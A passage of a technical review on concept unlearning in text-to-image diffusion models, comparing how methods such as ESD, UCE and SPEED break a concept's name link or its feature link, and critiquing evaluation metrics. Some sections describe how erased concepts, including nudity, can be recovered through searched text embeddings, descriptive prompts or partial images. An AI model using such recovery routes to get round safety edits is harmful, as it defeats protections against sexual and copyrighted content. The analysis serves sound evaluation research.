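# Testing whether unlearned concepts remain causally linked to their visual features in generative models

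## How image models connect names to pictures, and what unlearning changes

Concept unlearning, which many papers call concept erasure, alters a trained image-generating model so that it stops producing one chosen concept, such as horses, the style of Van Gogh or the character Pikachu, while still producing everything else. Developers want it because text-to-image models train on huge collections of web images and pick up copyrighted styles and sexual material from them. Filtering the data and retraining the model is slow and only partly effective. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts one such retraining, for Stable Diffusion 2.0, at 150,000 hours of processor time. On 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector still flagged 417 of the retrained model's images, compared with 796 for an earlier version trained without that filtering.

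A concept in an image model depends on two links. The name link makes the concept appear in the picture when a prompt names it. The feature link is the effect that the concept's visual features (for a horse, the mane, long muzzle and hooves) have on one another and on whether a whole horse appears, even when no prompt names one. A change to the model could break the name link and leave the feature link intact.

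### From noise to a picture

Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models, usually version 1.4. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) divides Stable Diffusion into an image autoencoder, a denoising network and a text encoder. The autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and can expand a latent back into a picture. The denoising network works only on latents, which saves much computation.

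Training starts by spoiling pictures. In the process that *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025) describes, each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, on a fixed schedule. The steps add up, so that after $t$ of them a clean latent $z_0$ has become

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$, the share of signal left, falls from 1 towards 0. The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ (the $\theta$ stands for its weights) receives the noisy latent, the step number and an encoded caption $c$, and predicts the noise. Training minimises the average squared error of that prediction:

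$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\bigr\|_2^2 .$$

This loss does not separate a concept's name from its looks. The word "horse" in a caption helps the prediction, and so does a neck already visible through the noise, because legs usually appear below it. A network trained this way would probably learn both links at once, and be able to use the one between neck and legs even when the caption doesn't mention a horse.

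Generation runs the process backwards from pure noise. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, set out one step of a widely used procedure, DDIM sampling. The network predicts the noise in $z_t$, and subtracting that noise gives a rough guess at the finished latent:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

The sampler then mixes the guess with the predicted noise again, at the slightly lower noise level of the step before:

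$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) .$$

After about fifty denoising steps, the decoder turns the last latent into an image. DDIM adds no randomness of its own, so for a given model the starting noise and the prompt determine the image. Researchers can therefore give the original and unlearned models the same noise and prompt, and attribute any difference between the images to the unlearning.

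### Where the words come in

The text encoder, in Stable Diffusion a language model from the CLIP family, turns a prompt into a series of vectors called embeddings. These reach the denoising network through its cross-attention layers, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, describe as the place where text tokens get their visual meaning. Two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn each text embedding $c_i$ into a key $k_i=W_kc_i$ and a value $v_i=W_vc_i$. Each region of the half-made picture supplies a query $q$. The better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value flows into that region:

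$$\text{output}\;\propto\;\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(q\,k^{\top}\bigr)\,v .$$

The name "horse" affects the picture through two matrix multiplications per layer, so changing the matrices changes the word's effect.

The network also has self-attention layers, which pass information between regions of the picture without using the text. In their paper on erasing concepts, Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, while self-attention contributed in both cases. This is an illustration from one block of the network rather than a measurement, but it fits the idea that the name link and the feature link run largely through different layers.

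One more mechanism strengthens the effect of the prompt. At every step of generation the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. This is classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+w\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\bigr) .$$

The first term is the prediction for the empty prompt. The difference in brackets is the direction in which the prompt moves the picture, and the guidance scale $w$ multiplies it. When $w$ is 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction for the prompt, but image generators use a larger value, often 7.5. If the two predictions are the same, the prompt has no effect, and the model produces whatever picture the noise leads to.

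### What the unlearning methods alter

*Not All Steps Matter* (2026) sorts unlearning methods into three families. Some train the weights further, some compute new weights from a formula, and some leave the weights alone and intervene during generation.

The training family goes back to Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, the method that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues proposed in 2023. Its aim is a model that makes an image less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

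$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}} ,$$

where $\theta^*$ marks the frozen original and $\eta$ sets the strength. Bayes' rule and some algebra turn this into a target for the noise prediction:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\,\bigl(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\bigr) .$$

The unlearning target is the guidance formula with its sign reversed, computed by the frozen original model. A copy of the model is trained to match this target over a thousand small updates, using partly denoised images that it generates from the concept's name, so no training images are needed. The target constrains the copy's prediction only when the name is in the prompt. The objective doesn't specify what the network should do when the prompt is empty but the partly denoised image already shows a feature of the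 concept, such as a mane.

The result depends heavily on which weights are updated. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the others. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it from images whose prompts named him and barely affected other artists' styles. ESD-u also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from those of other artists. They therefore recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for content that should be removed regardless of the prompt. The effect on other artists' styles suggests that ESD-u affects visual features as well as the name, though it could equally be general damage to the model.

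In *SDErasure*, a more recent descendant, Miao, Fang and colleagues report that each concept depends on a small number of critical denoising steps. Their method finds those steps by using the diffusion model itself as a classifier, then trains only on them, shifting the model's predictions towards those for a substitute, or anchor, concept.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) belongs to the formula-based family and generalises two earlier editing methods, TIME for image models and MEMIT for language models. It leaves every weight as it was except $W_k$ and $W_v$, and chooses new values $W$ for these so that each name in a set $E$ produces the output that used to belong to some other text $c_i^*$, while a set $P$ of other concepts keeps its old output:

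$$\min_W\;\sum_{c_i\in E}\bigl\|Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^{*}\bigr\|_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\bigl\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\bigr\|_2^2 .$$

UCE changes what a name maps to, so an artist's name might map to plain "art". The edit can be solved for exactly, so it takes less than a minute. In their UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 100 artists at once before image quality suffered. When they erased 500, a score for how well pictures match their captions dropped from 31.3 to 21.1. UCE is close to a pure edit of the name link, because it leaves unchanged the layers in which parts of the picture affect each other.

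*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that UCE does not completely cut the link between a concept's name and its pictures. Other embeddings, which need not correspond to any actual phrase, can still evoke the concept. The paper's method, RECE, computes such an embedding, erases it with UCE's formula, and repeats. It also penalizes large embeddings, because erasing them without this penalty badly damaged unrelated pictures. On the 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector registered 646 detections for the original model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

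Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce a newer method in this family in *SPEED*. They point out that UCE only balances erasure against damage to the kept concepts, and that this damage builds up as more names are erased. SPEED allows only those changes to the matrices that leave the output for every kept concept exactly as it was (in linear algebra, changes in the null space of the kept concepts). Fewer such changes exist as the list of kept concepts grows, so the method first drops from the list the concepts that the edit would hardly disturb. It erases 100 concepts in five seconds.

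Two blunter approaches directly make the model less likely to generate the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) includes both in its comparison. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training updates for the concept. The task-vector method first trains the network to produce the concept more readily, then reverses the direction of the resulting weight change and applies it to the original weights.

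*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to resist recovery of an erased concept. The first stage alternates between erasing the concept and searching for text embeddings that bring it back, and keeps every embedding it finds. The second stage discards the repeatedly edited model and fine-tunes the original once, away from all the collected embeddings, with an anchor concept to protect ordinary pictures. Because the search covers only text embeddings, the defence covers routes to the concept that pass through the text.

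The third family does not edit the model. *SAeUron* (2025), by Cywiński and Deja, attaches a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the denoising network. The SAE is a small auxiliary network that splits activations, the numbers a layer computes while processing an input, into many separate directions, here called units. During generation, SAeUron suppresses the units associated with the unwanted concept, which slows the model by about 10%. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that steering with such units to unlearn horses left systematic artifacts in the pictures, even though the units detected horses well.

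Studies of unlearning still routinely test the methods from 2023 and 2024, and now also include SPEED and SDErasure. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined six methods on thirteen concepts: SPEED, SDErasure, ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE and MACE, a 2024 method that combines attention edits with light fine-tuning. The newer methods were not always more effective. The audit includes a case only if the original model produces the concept on request and the unlearned model does not, and seven of the thirteen SPEED cases were excluded. The same original model met its condition for all seven concepts when other methods were tested, so SPEED probably failed to suppress them.

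Nearly all of this evidence comes from older architectures. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have evaluated the training methods mostly on U-Nets, such as the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and much less on the transformers behind Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux. Formula-based edits may not carry over either. *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports that the usual ones often fail on the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

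### The name-prompt test

The usual way to check whether an unlearning method has worked is to prompt the unlearned model with the concept's name, generate a batch of images and run a classifier over them. The detector rate is the share of images in which the classifier finds the concept. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) describes the two customary scores, which are unlearning accuracy for the suppression of the target and retain accuracy for everything the model should have kept.

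The ESD paper set the pattern for testing object erasure. Gandikota and colleagues made ten ESD-u models, each with one object class erased, and generated 500 images per class from the prompt "an image of a" followed by the class name. On average, a standard image classifier recognised the class in 78.2% of the original model's images and in 12.6% of images generated after that class was erased. Recognition of the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%.

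The averages include some unusual cases. The original model scored only 15.6% on cassette players, so there was little to suppress. The score for churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2% because the unlearned model removed the crosses but kept the buildings. Similarly, parachutes sometimes lost their ribs. In these two cases, ESD-u removed a distinctive visual feature but left most of the concept intact, which a single yes-or-no label per image records only as a partial failure.

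Lu and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on seven methods, averaging over ten objects and three art styles:

| Method | What it alters | Concept found when named (%) | Unrelated concepts recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | text matrices in cross-attention | 4.4 | 75.0 |
| RECE | the same, repeatedly | 4.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | cross-attention layers | 3.6 | 71.3 |
| Task vector | denoising network | 2.2 | 60.4 |
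| ESD-u | layers other than cross-attention | 1.0 | 70.4 |
| Gradient ascent | denoising network | 0.6 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | denoising network, against recovery | 0.0 | 52.8 |

All seven methods pass on the measure in the first column, with scores within 4.4 points of each other. Yet they range from an edit of two matrices per layer to methods that remove much of the model's ability to draw unrelated things. The second column suggests that the methods changed the network in very different ways. It does not show what happened to the concept, since a method can do widespread damage without removing the concept.

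Lu and colleagues explain why passing an unlearning test does not prove that a model has lost the concept. An ordinary diffusion model given a meaningless string such as "asdf hjasfk" draws a coherent picture of something unrelated. A model that has unlearned dogs does the same when given the prompt "image of a dog". Under the guidance formula, the word "dog" has almost no effect once the model's prediction for it is close to its prediction for an empty prompt. The network then draws something else, but the way it processes fur and muzzles may be unchanged.

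A near-zero detector rate cannot distinguish a reference model, which never learned what a dog looks like, from a model that retains this knowledge but no longer responds to the word "dog". Shi and colleagues therefore begin their audit with a concept that is already absent from the outputs, and treat its removal from the model as still unproven. SAeUron's design shows the same problem. SAeUron has leading reported scores on UnlearnCanvas, a standard benchmark for unlearning, but it leaves all the original weights in place. Kumar and colleagues observe that detaching its autoencoder restores the original behaviour.

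## What it would mean for the link to be broken

A test needs a situation in which a model that has lost the concept of horses would draw a different picture from one that only ignores the word. Which situations count depends on what unlearning should achieve, and papers in this field define that differently. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) considers only prompts that contain the concept, and requires a recognition model to give every resulting image some other label. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) requires that textual descriptions of the concept no longer lead to its images. *Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) goes much further, requiring the concept to stay improbable from any partly generated image, even after someone has tampered with that image. A model that still links the concept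 to its visual features could meet the first definition but fail the last.

### A diagram for ordering the tests

A causal diagram makes it easier to see which part of the model each definition covers. It helps order the tests, but it is not an established account of how the network works.

Suppose a prompt contains a name $N$ ("horse"), some descriptive words $D$ ("long mane, hooves"), or both. At denoising step $t$ the half-made picture already shows some visual features $F_t$. From all of this the network computes activations, and some of them may form a concept state $S_t$, a pattern that stands for "horse" regardless of what brought it about. The concept state then shapes the features of the slightly cleaner picture at the next step:

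$$\left.\begin{aligned}&N\ \text{(name)}\\&D\ \text{(descriptive words)}\\&F_t\ \text{(features so far)}\end{aligned}\right\}\;\longrightarrow\;S_t\ \text{(concept state)}\;\longrightarrow\;F_{t-1}\;\longrightarrow\;\cdots\;\longrightarrow\;X\ \text{(image)}$$

Other arrows in the causal diagram bypass the concept state. The word "mane" can put a mane in the picture without any horse-like pattern in the activations, and one feature can affect another directly. Features and the concept state also influence each other, but a causal diagram must not contain loops. Numbering the steps avoids this, because a mane at one step affects the concept state, which affects the hooves at a later step.

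The network might hold many small associations between pairs of features rather than a single concept state, in which case $S_t$ is only shorthand for those associations.

The idea of a concept as a hidden cause does have a formal version. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, start from the way captioned images come about. The world produces a picture, a person sums up its content in a set of hidden variables, and the caption follows from those variables. If $u$ stands for the hidden variables, $q$ for a prompt and $x$ for an image, then

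$$p(x\mid q)=\int p(x\mid u)\,p(u\mid q)\,du .$$

A prompt specifies a probability distribution over concepts. The prompt "a nurse" makes a hospital background likely without mentioning one, and "a person" leaves the person's sex open.

Two points in this theory matter for unlearning. First, every prompt specifies a distribution over concepts, but some distributions correspond to no prompt, so a model might be able to draw things that users cannot request in text. Second, some concepts are hard to edit separately. Wang and colleagues call an image causally separable with respect to two concepts if each concept determines its own part of the image regardless of the other. Species and sex are not causally separable, because male deer have antlers and men do not, and the paper's method for editing one concept at a time failed on this example. A horse's features may be just as hard to separate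 from those of other animals.

However, the hidden variables in this theory belong to the process that produced the training data, and the theory assumes that the model has learned the resulting distribution exactly. Unlearning deliberately violates that assumption. The theory gives a reason to represent concepts as causes, but it cannot show that an unlearned network still contains a concept state. The same limit applies to *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), which treats concepts as hidden variables behind text and lets them depend on one another in any way.

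### The two links as effects of interventions

An arrow in the diagram stands for what happens when an experimenter changes something. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $do(N=\text{horse})$ means that someone sets the name to "horse" and leaves everything else that feeds into the process, such as the random starting noise, as it was. If $H$ is the event that a horse appears in the image, the name link is

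$$L_{\text{name}}=P\bigl(H\mid do(N=\text{horse})\bigr)-P\bigl(H\mid do(N=\varnothing)\bigr),$$

where $\varnothing$ means no name. Typing a prompt is already an intervention of this kind, so the usual name-prompt test measures the first of these probabilities directly.

For the feature link the prompt stays empty, and the experimenter puts a feature into the half-made picture or takes it out. The effect of feature $i$ (say, a mane) at step $t$ on feature $j$ (say, hooves) in the finished image is

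$$L_{i\to j}(t)=P\bigl(F^{\,j}_0=1\mid do(F^{\,i}_t=1)\bigr)-P\bigl(F^{\,j}_0=1\mid do(F^{\,i}_t=0)\bigr),\qquad N=D=\varnothing .$$

Replacing $F^{\,j}_0=1$ with $H$ gives the effect of the mane on the whole horse. The feature link therefore has a separate value for each pair of features and each step, and unlearning could weaken some of these values and leave others intact. The natural benchmark for "broken" is the value in a reference model, which need not be zero, because a model trained on donkeys and zebras but never on horses would still put legs under a neck.

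These definitions concern causal effects, which correlation alone cannot establish. When the original model draws horses on request, manes and hooves appear together, but the word "horse" could produce both without either influencing the other. Similarly, a classifier may be able to read "horse" off the network's activations even if later layers don't use that information. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) draws this distinction for language models and tests it by removing either the concept's part of the activations or everything else, then measuring how the model's predictions change.

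A cause can be sufficient for an effect without being necessary. In the original model, the name "horse" was close to sufficient for producing a horse, but it wasn't necessary if a half-drawn horse could produce the same result. Unlearning that breaks the name link means the name is no longer sufficient, but other sufficient causes may remain. If an experimenter inserts a pattern of activations and a horse appears, the pattern is sufficient under those conditions. To find out whether it is also necessary, the experimenter has to block it and see whether horses disappear. A classifier still recognised many of the churches that ESD-u left without crosses, so a cross is not necessary for a recognisable church.

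### Four possible outcomes

A successful name-prompt test is compatible with at least four different changes to the network. They predict different results once the tests go beyond the name:

| What unlearning did | Name prompt | Feature prompt | Partial image | Intervention on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke only the name link | no horse | horse | the model completes the horse | inserting the original concept state produces a horse |
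| Put the concept state out of reach of text | no horse | some separate features, no horse | the model completes the horse | inserting the original concept state produces a horse |
| Kept the features but stopped them combining | no horse | manes and hooves on some other animal | the added parts do not belong to a horse | single features respond, but no whole horse appears |
| Damaged the features | no horse | manes or hooves missing or malformed | the missing features stay missing or malformed | neither a horse nor sound features appear |

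If unlearning breaks only the link to the concept's name, the model still responds normally to a description of the concept. UCE comes closest to this, but the matrices it edits also process descriptive words, so an edit aimed at "horse" may change how the model responds to "mane".

A concept state that text cannot reach is harder to detect, because no prompt produces the concept. Only tests that act through the image or the activations would make the model generate a horse again.

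The feature link itself is broken when the features survive but no longer combine. The model could still draw a mane on a lion and hooves on a cow, but a mane would no longer make hooves more likely. Damage to the features also breaks the link, but only because little is left to connect. A smeared mane on a zebra is a sign of such damage, which should also show up in other animals.

Real cases may be mixed, with the mane lost but the hooves intact, for instance. Unlearning may also add a mechanism to the network. ESD's training target points away from the concept, so a model trained on it might still form the concept state and then steer away from it. Such a model could resemble one whose concept state can't be reached from text, except that disabling the steering would be enough to bring horses back.

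The partial-image column needs the most care, because any competent denoiser given nearly all of a horse will finish it, even one never trained on horses. The prediction that the model completes the horse is therefore informative only where a reference model would not complete it.

### Suppression, removal and what replaces the concept

A model has suppressed a concept, such as horses, if it has lost only the link from the name to the concept, or if no text can produce its internal state for the concept. It doesn't draw horses but is still able to. To remove the concept, training must also eliminate that ability, either by stopping the model from combining the features or by erasing the features themselves. Sharma and colleagues call suppression "concealment" and argue that the usual training objectives separate a concept from its prompts without making the model forget it.

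*SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025) sorts unlearning methods for language models by whether their designers intended removal or suppression. It classes gradient ascent and task vectors as removal, and edits to sparse autoencoder units as suppression. However, it discusses evidence that many methods designed for removal work like suppression. It also points out that suppression is sometimes enough. Filtering harmful knowledge may only require controlling outputs, whereas a data protection law may require removing the information itself.

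Lu and colleagues propose a more mechanical distinction for image models. In their account, guidance-based avoidance redirects the model to other concepts when the prompt names the target. Destruction-based removal leaves the guidance intact and makes images of the target less likely even without a prompt. Bayes' rule shows where the two differ. For an image $x$ and a named concept $y$,

$$p(x\mid y)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

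Avoidance changes $p(y\mid x)$, the model's association between the image and the name. Destruction lowers $p(x)$ for images that show the concept. In the classifier-free guidance formula, avoidance changes the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, while destruction changes the prediction without the prompt.

Avoidance therefore corresponds roughly to a broken name link. Destruction covers two of the four outcomes, because images of horses become improbable both when the features stop combining and when they deteriorate. Destruction also comes in degrees, since a model that has become ten times less likely to generate a horse without a prompt can still generate one.

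To see which mechanism a method uses, Lu and colleagues tracked what replaces a concept as unlearning proceeds. They made versions of each model with progressively stronger edits, prompted every version with the concept's name and generated 25 images per concept. They then embedded the images with CLIP's image encoder and measured how far the average embedding had moved from the original model's average.

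With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit, and the concept changed gradually into something nearby. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the images changed abruptly, then changed little more as the edit grew stronger. By that point they resembled images generated without a prompt. *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, a workshop paper by the same group, also measured how varied the replacement images were. They stayed similar to one another under gradient ascent and became much more varied under both forms of ESD, with task vectors in between.

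The proposed explanation is that after destruction, the prompt still guides the model towards the target. The model can't generate the target, so it produces the nearest thing it draws easily, which the workshop paper calls a memory sink. Under gradient ascent, for example, an erased English springer spaniel turned into one particular other kind of dog. After avoidance, the prompt no longer guides the model towards the target, so the starting noise determines what appears.

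To check whether such sinks existed before unlearning, the researchers searched for text embeddings that would reproduce the replacement images in the original and edited models. They then generated 100 images from each embedding and measured their average distance from the replacement. Across four concepts, the distances ranged from 2.58 to 4.79 in the original model and from 3.87 to 6.81 in the edited ones, with the original closer for three of the four. So the original model could already draw the replacements, but this doesn't show that they were its most likely alternatives, since such a search can find embeddings for many kinds of pictures.

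The tracing results have other possible explanations. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also produce consistent replacements. An edit that maps a painter's name to "art" would produce them by design and leave the painter's style untouched. The workshop paper suggests that the important difference may instead be whether training depends on a prompt. It describes gradient ascent and task vectors as learning from images alone and ESD as learning from the name. But it also says that gradient-ascent training pairs each image with its prompt, so this explanation does not fully fit either.

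The tracing experiment tests the feature link only indirectly, because every image in it comes from a prompt that contains the concept's name. Its classification of methods also doesn't match the layers they edit. For example, ESD-u doesn't edit cross-attention but still behaves like avoidance. Some methods that had looked destructive, such as task vectors and STEREO, gave mixed results when the researchers supplied partial images or added noise during generation.

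### Does zero leakage establish removal?

Some papers hope to replace such behavioural evidence with a guarantee. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, define residual leakage as the mutual information between a concept and the images:

$$I(C;X)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(c,x)\,\|\,p(c)\,p(x)\bigr).$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 if it does not, $X$ is the image, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the joint distribution of $C$ and $X$ is from independence. As *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, mutual information captures every form of statistical dependence, including nonlinear dependence. Leakage is therefore zero exactly when prompts with and without the concept produce the same distribution of images.

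This does not amount to removal. If a filter deleted "horse" from every prompt before it reached the original model, two prompts that differed only in that word would produce the same distribution of images. Leakage would be zero, although the model's weights would be unchanged and the feature link would be as strong as before. A model that drew a horse for every prompt would also have zero leakage, because the name would make no difference.

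The measure can also be misleadingly high. Suppose a model has lost the concept of a horse and draws a cow whenever a prompt contains the word "horse". Leakage is then high because the images reveal whether the word was in the prompt. Memory sinks would count as leakage for the same reason.

Fu and colleagues claim that zero leakage under ordinary prompts carries over to adversarial ones, since the images still come from $P(X\mid C)$. But that distribution is an average over prompts:

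$$P(X\mid C=c)=\sum_q P(X\mid q)\,P(q\mid C=c).$$

Changing the mix of prompts changes the average. Suppose one in a hundred prompts without the name is a feature prompt and always produces a horse, while the other ninety-nine never do. If prompts with the name also produce a horse one time in a hundred, and the images match in every other respect, leakage is zero. But someone who uses only feature prompts gets a horse every time. If half the test set is feature prompts and the other half is prompts with the name, leakage is far above zero, which contradicts the claim.

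The paper's numerical bound does not help. It states that

$$I(C;X)\le\log\frac{1}{1-2e^*},$$

where $e^*$ is the error rate of the best possible classifier that guesses from an image whether its prompt contained the concept. According to the text, leakage vanishes as the classifier approaches chance, $e^*=0.5$. At that point $1-2e^*$ approaches zero and the bound grows without limit. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the leakage here, as if it gave an upper one. For equally frequent classes, a standard inequality does give an upper bound of $1-2e^*$ bits, which falls to zero as it should. Even the corrected bound concerns only the name's effect on the images.

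Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information*, start from a better definition. Thorough erasure, for them, means that no image from the unlearned model shows the concept, so that $p(y\mid x)$ approaches zero for every generated $x$. A model that always drew horses would fail. To judge the images they use the original model, and compare its noise predictions with and without the concept's name:

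$$\mathcal I(x,y)=\tfrac12\int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\bigl\|\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha)-\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha\mid y)\bigr\|_2^2\,d\alpha ,$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the image at noise level $\alpha$. If the two predictions agree at every level, the name tells the original model nothing about the image.

But the model can still draw the concept when this quantity is at its minimum of zero. At that point $p(x\mid y)=p(x)$, and by Bayes' rule $p(y\mid x)=p(y)$, which is the concept's ordinary frequency. Cheng and colleagues train towards the distribution of images that the original model draws without conditioning on the concept, because it is the closest to the original of those that are independent of the name. That distribution includes some images of horses. A model that matched it perfectly would also continue a half-drawn horse just as the original does with an empty prompt, so the feature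 link would remain.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) instead measures residual knowledge inside a language model. It defines this knowledge in terms of the information about the forgotten data that the original and unlearned models' internal representations share. It estimates this by training a decoder on each model and requiring the two to agree. Applied to images, such a measure could reveal that the model with the filtered prompts still holds information about horses, provided that the decoders work on pictures of horses and not just on prompts. It would show only that the information is present, so testing whether the network uses it would still require an intervention.

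### What to ask of ideal unlearning

For Ren and colleagues, the ideal is the model that developers would get by retraining without the data in question, and unlearning should come as close as possible to that model's outputs. Extended from ordinary outputs to interventions, the same idea gives a usable criterion for the feature link. For every intervention $a$ in a chosen set of tests,

$$P_{\text{unlearned}}\bigl(H\mid do(a)\bigr)\approx P_{\text{reference}}\bigl(H\mid do(a)\bigr).$$

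The comparison also fixes a problem with Sharma and colleagues' definition, which requires the probability of the concept to be close to zero from every intermediate picture under any adversarial perturbation. Without a limit on its size, a perturbation can turn the intermediate picture into an almost finished horse, so every working denoiser, including a reference model, would fail the test.

Retraining is expensive, and "without the data" is imprecise. Developers could delete only the pictures with "horse" in the caption or every picture that shows a horse, even in the background, and these choices would produce different reference models.

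Defining the concept raises a similar difficulty. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes a keyword as a point estimate that misses most of the ways to express a concept. For example, a user can request a banana without naming it, as a yellow fruit that monkeys love. The paper's method trains on many prompts instead of one, but it builds them by adding contexts to the concept's name. It therefore covers more uses of the name but doesn't train directly on descriptions that omit it.

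Ideal unlearning also has to preserve other concepts. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) calls for suppressing the target across paraphrases and adversarial inputs while keeping other concepts close to the original model. *Mass Concept Erasure* adds that erasing many specific concepts should leave the broader category intact, so a model that has unlearned several breeds of dog should still draw dogs. Unlearning therefore can't broadly damage visual features, since the remaining dogs need fur and muzzles. The best result would be a model that keeps the features but no longer combines them into the target. It is unclear how far that is possible for a character such as Pikachu, because a model that can combine any set of described features could produce the character from a full enough description.

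The boundary is even harder to draw for artistic styles. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase related styles such as Edvard Munch's, and whether erasing Munch's should erase Van Gogh's. The retraining standard suggests that Munch's style should stay, because a model trained without Van Gogh's paintings could still learn from Munch's. But that model would also learn some of the brushwork the two painters share, so it might produce something fairly close to a Van Gogh from a description. Someone who wants no Van Gogh-like pictures at all would need a stricter standard, which would probably also make the model worse at Munch's style.

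Researchers can measure how erasing one concept affects another. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* treats concepts as a graph and examines how erasing one affects the rest. Researchers can also erase Van Gogh and test Munch, then do the opposite, and the two effects may differ. Lu and colleagues think current methods cannot control such effects, though they find that destructive methods harm related concepts more than avoidance does. Researchers testing the feature link therefore need to decide in advance whether Munch's style should survive. If it should, swirling brushstrokes in an unlearned model's pictures are not by themselves evidence that Van Gogh's style remains.

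## Prompts that describe features instead of naming the concept

A feature prompt describes what a concept looks like without naming it. A feature prompt for a horse might describe a large grazing animal with a long muzzle, a flowing mane and hooves. If unlearning broke only the link between the name and the concept, the unlearned model should still draw a horse. The test requires only typing prompts and looking at pictures, so researchers can run it on a model whose weights they can't inspect.

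A language model now usually writes the descriptions. People then check that they can recognise the concept from the text, and the original model generates images from the same prompts to test whether the descriptions can produce the concept. The rate at which a detector finds the concept in the unlearned model's images can be interpreted only after both checks.

In an early experiment, Gandikota and colleagues tested the opposite direction. They used ESD-x to unlearn five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, including "Famous Tower in Paris" and "The metallic lacework giant of Paris", and then prompted with the tower's name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in 38 on average from the edited models. They concluded that ESD responds to the meaning of a phrase and not just to its words. They also unlearned the name and prompted with the paraphrases, and report similar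 results but give no numbers.

About half the towers still appeared after erasure, so the name and the paraphrases seem to overlap only partly inside the model. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so the overlap lies in how the network uses text. The experiment does not show whether iron latticework in a partly generated image still leads the model to generate the rest of the tower.

### How a description reaches the concept

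Stable Diffusion's text encoder produces embeddings for the words of a prompt, for a start marker, and for the end-of-text markers that fill the remaining space. It processes the prompt from left to right, so the embedding for "striped" can't depend on a mane mentioned later, but the end-of-text embeddings can depend on the whole prompt. CLIP's training used an end-of-text embedding to match whole captions with pictures, so a name and a description that suit the same pictures can end up with similar end-of-text embeddings.

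In *TRCE*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) report, drawing partly on earlier studies, that the end-of-text embeddings carry the meaning of the whole prompt and mainly affect the prominent regions of the picture. When they set the attention to these embeddings to zero, the picture changed dramatically, although every word of the prompt was still in place. Their unlearning method therefore edits the cross-attention matrices using the first end-of-text embedding of each training prompt, instead of the embedding of a keyword. Through these embeddings, "stripes", "hooves" and "mane" can together evoke a zebra, even though none of these words means "zebra".

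This also explains how an edit to a name can affect descriptions. Consider a simplified version of UCE that redirects a single name embedding $c$ to a substitute $c^*$, and that replaces the list of kept concepts with a general penalty $\lambda$ on changing the matrix $W$. The best new matrix is

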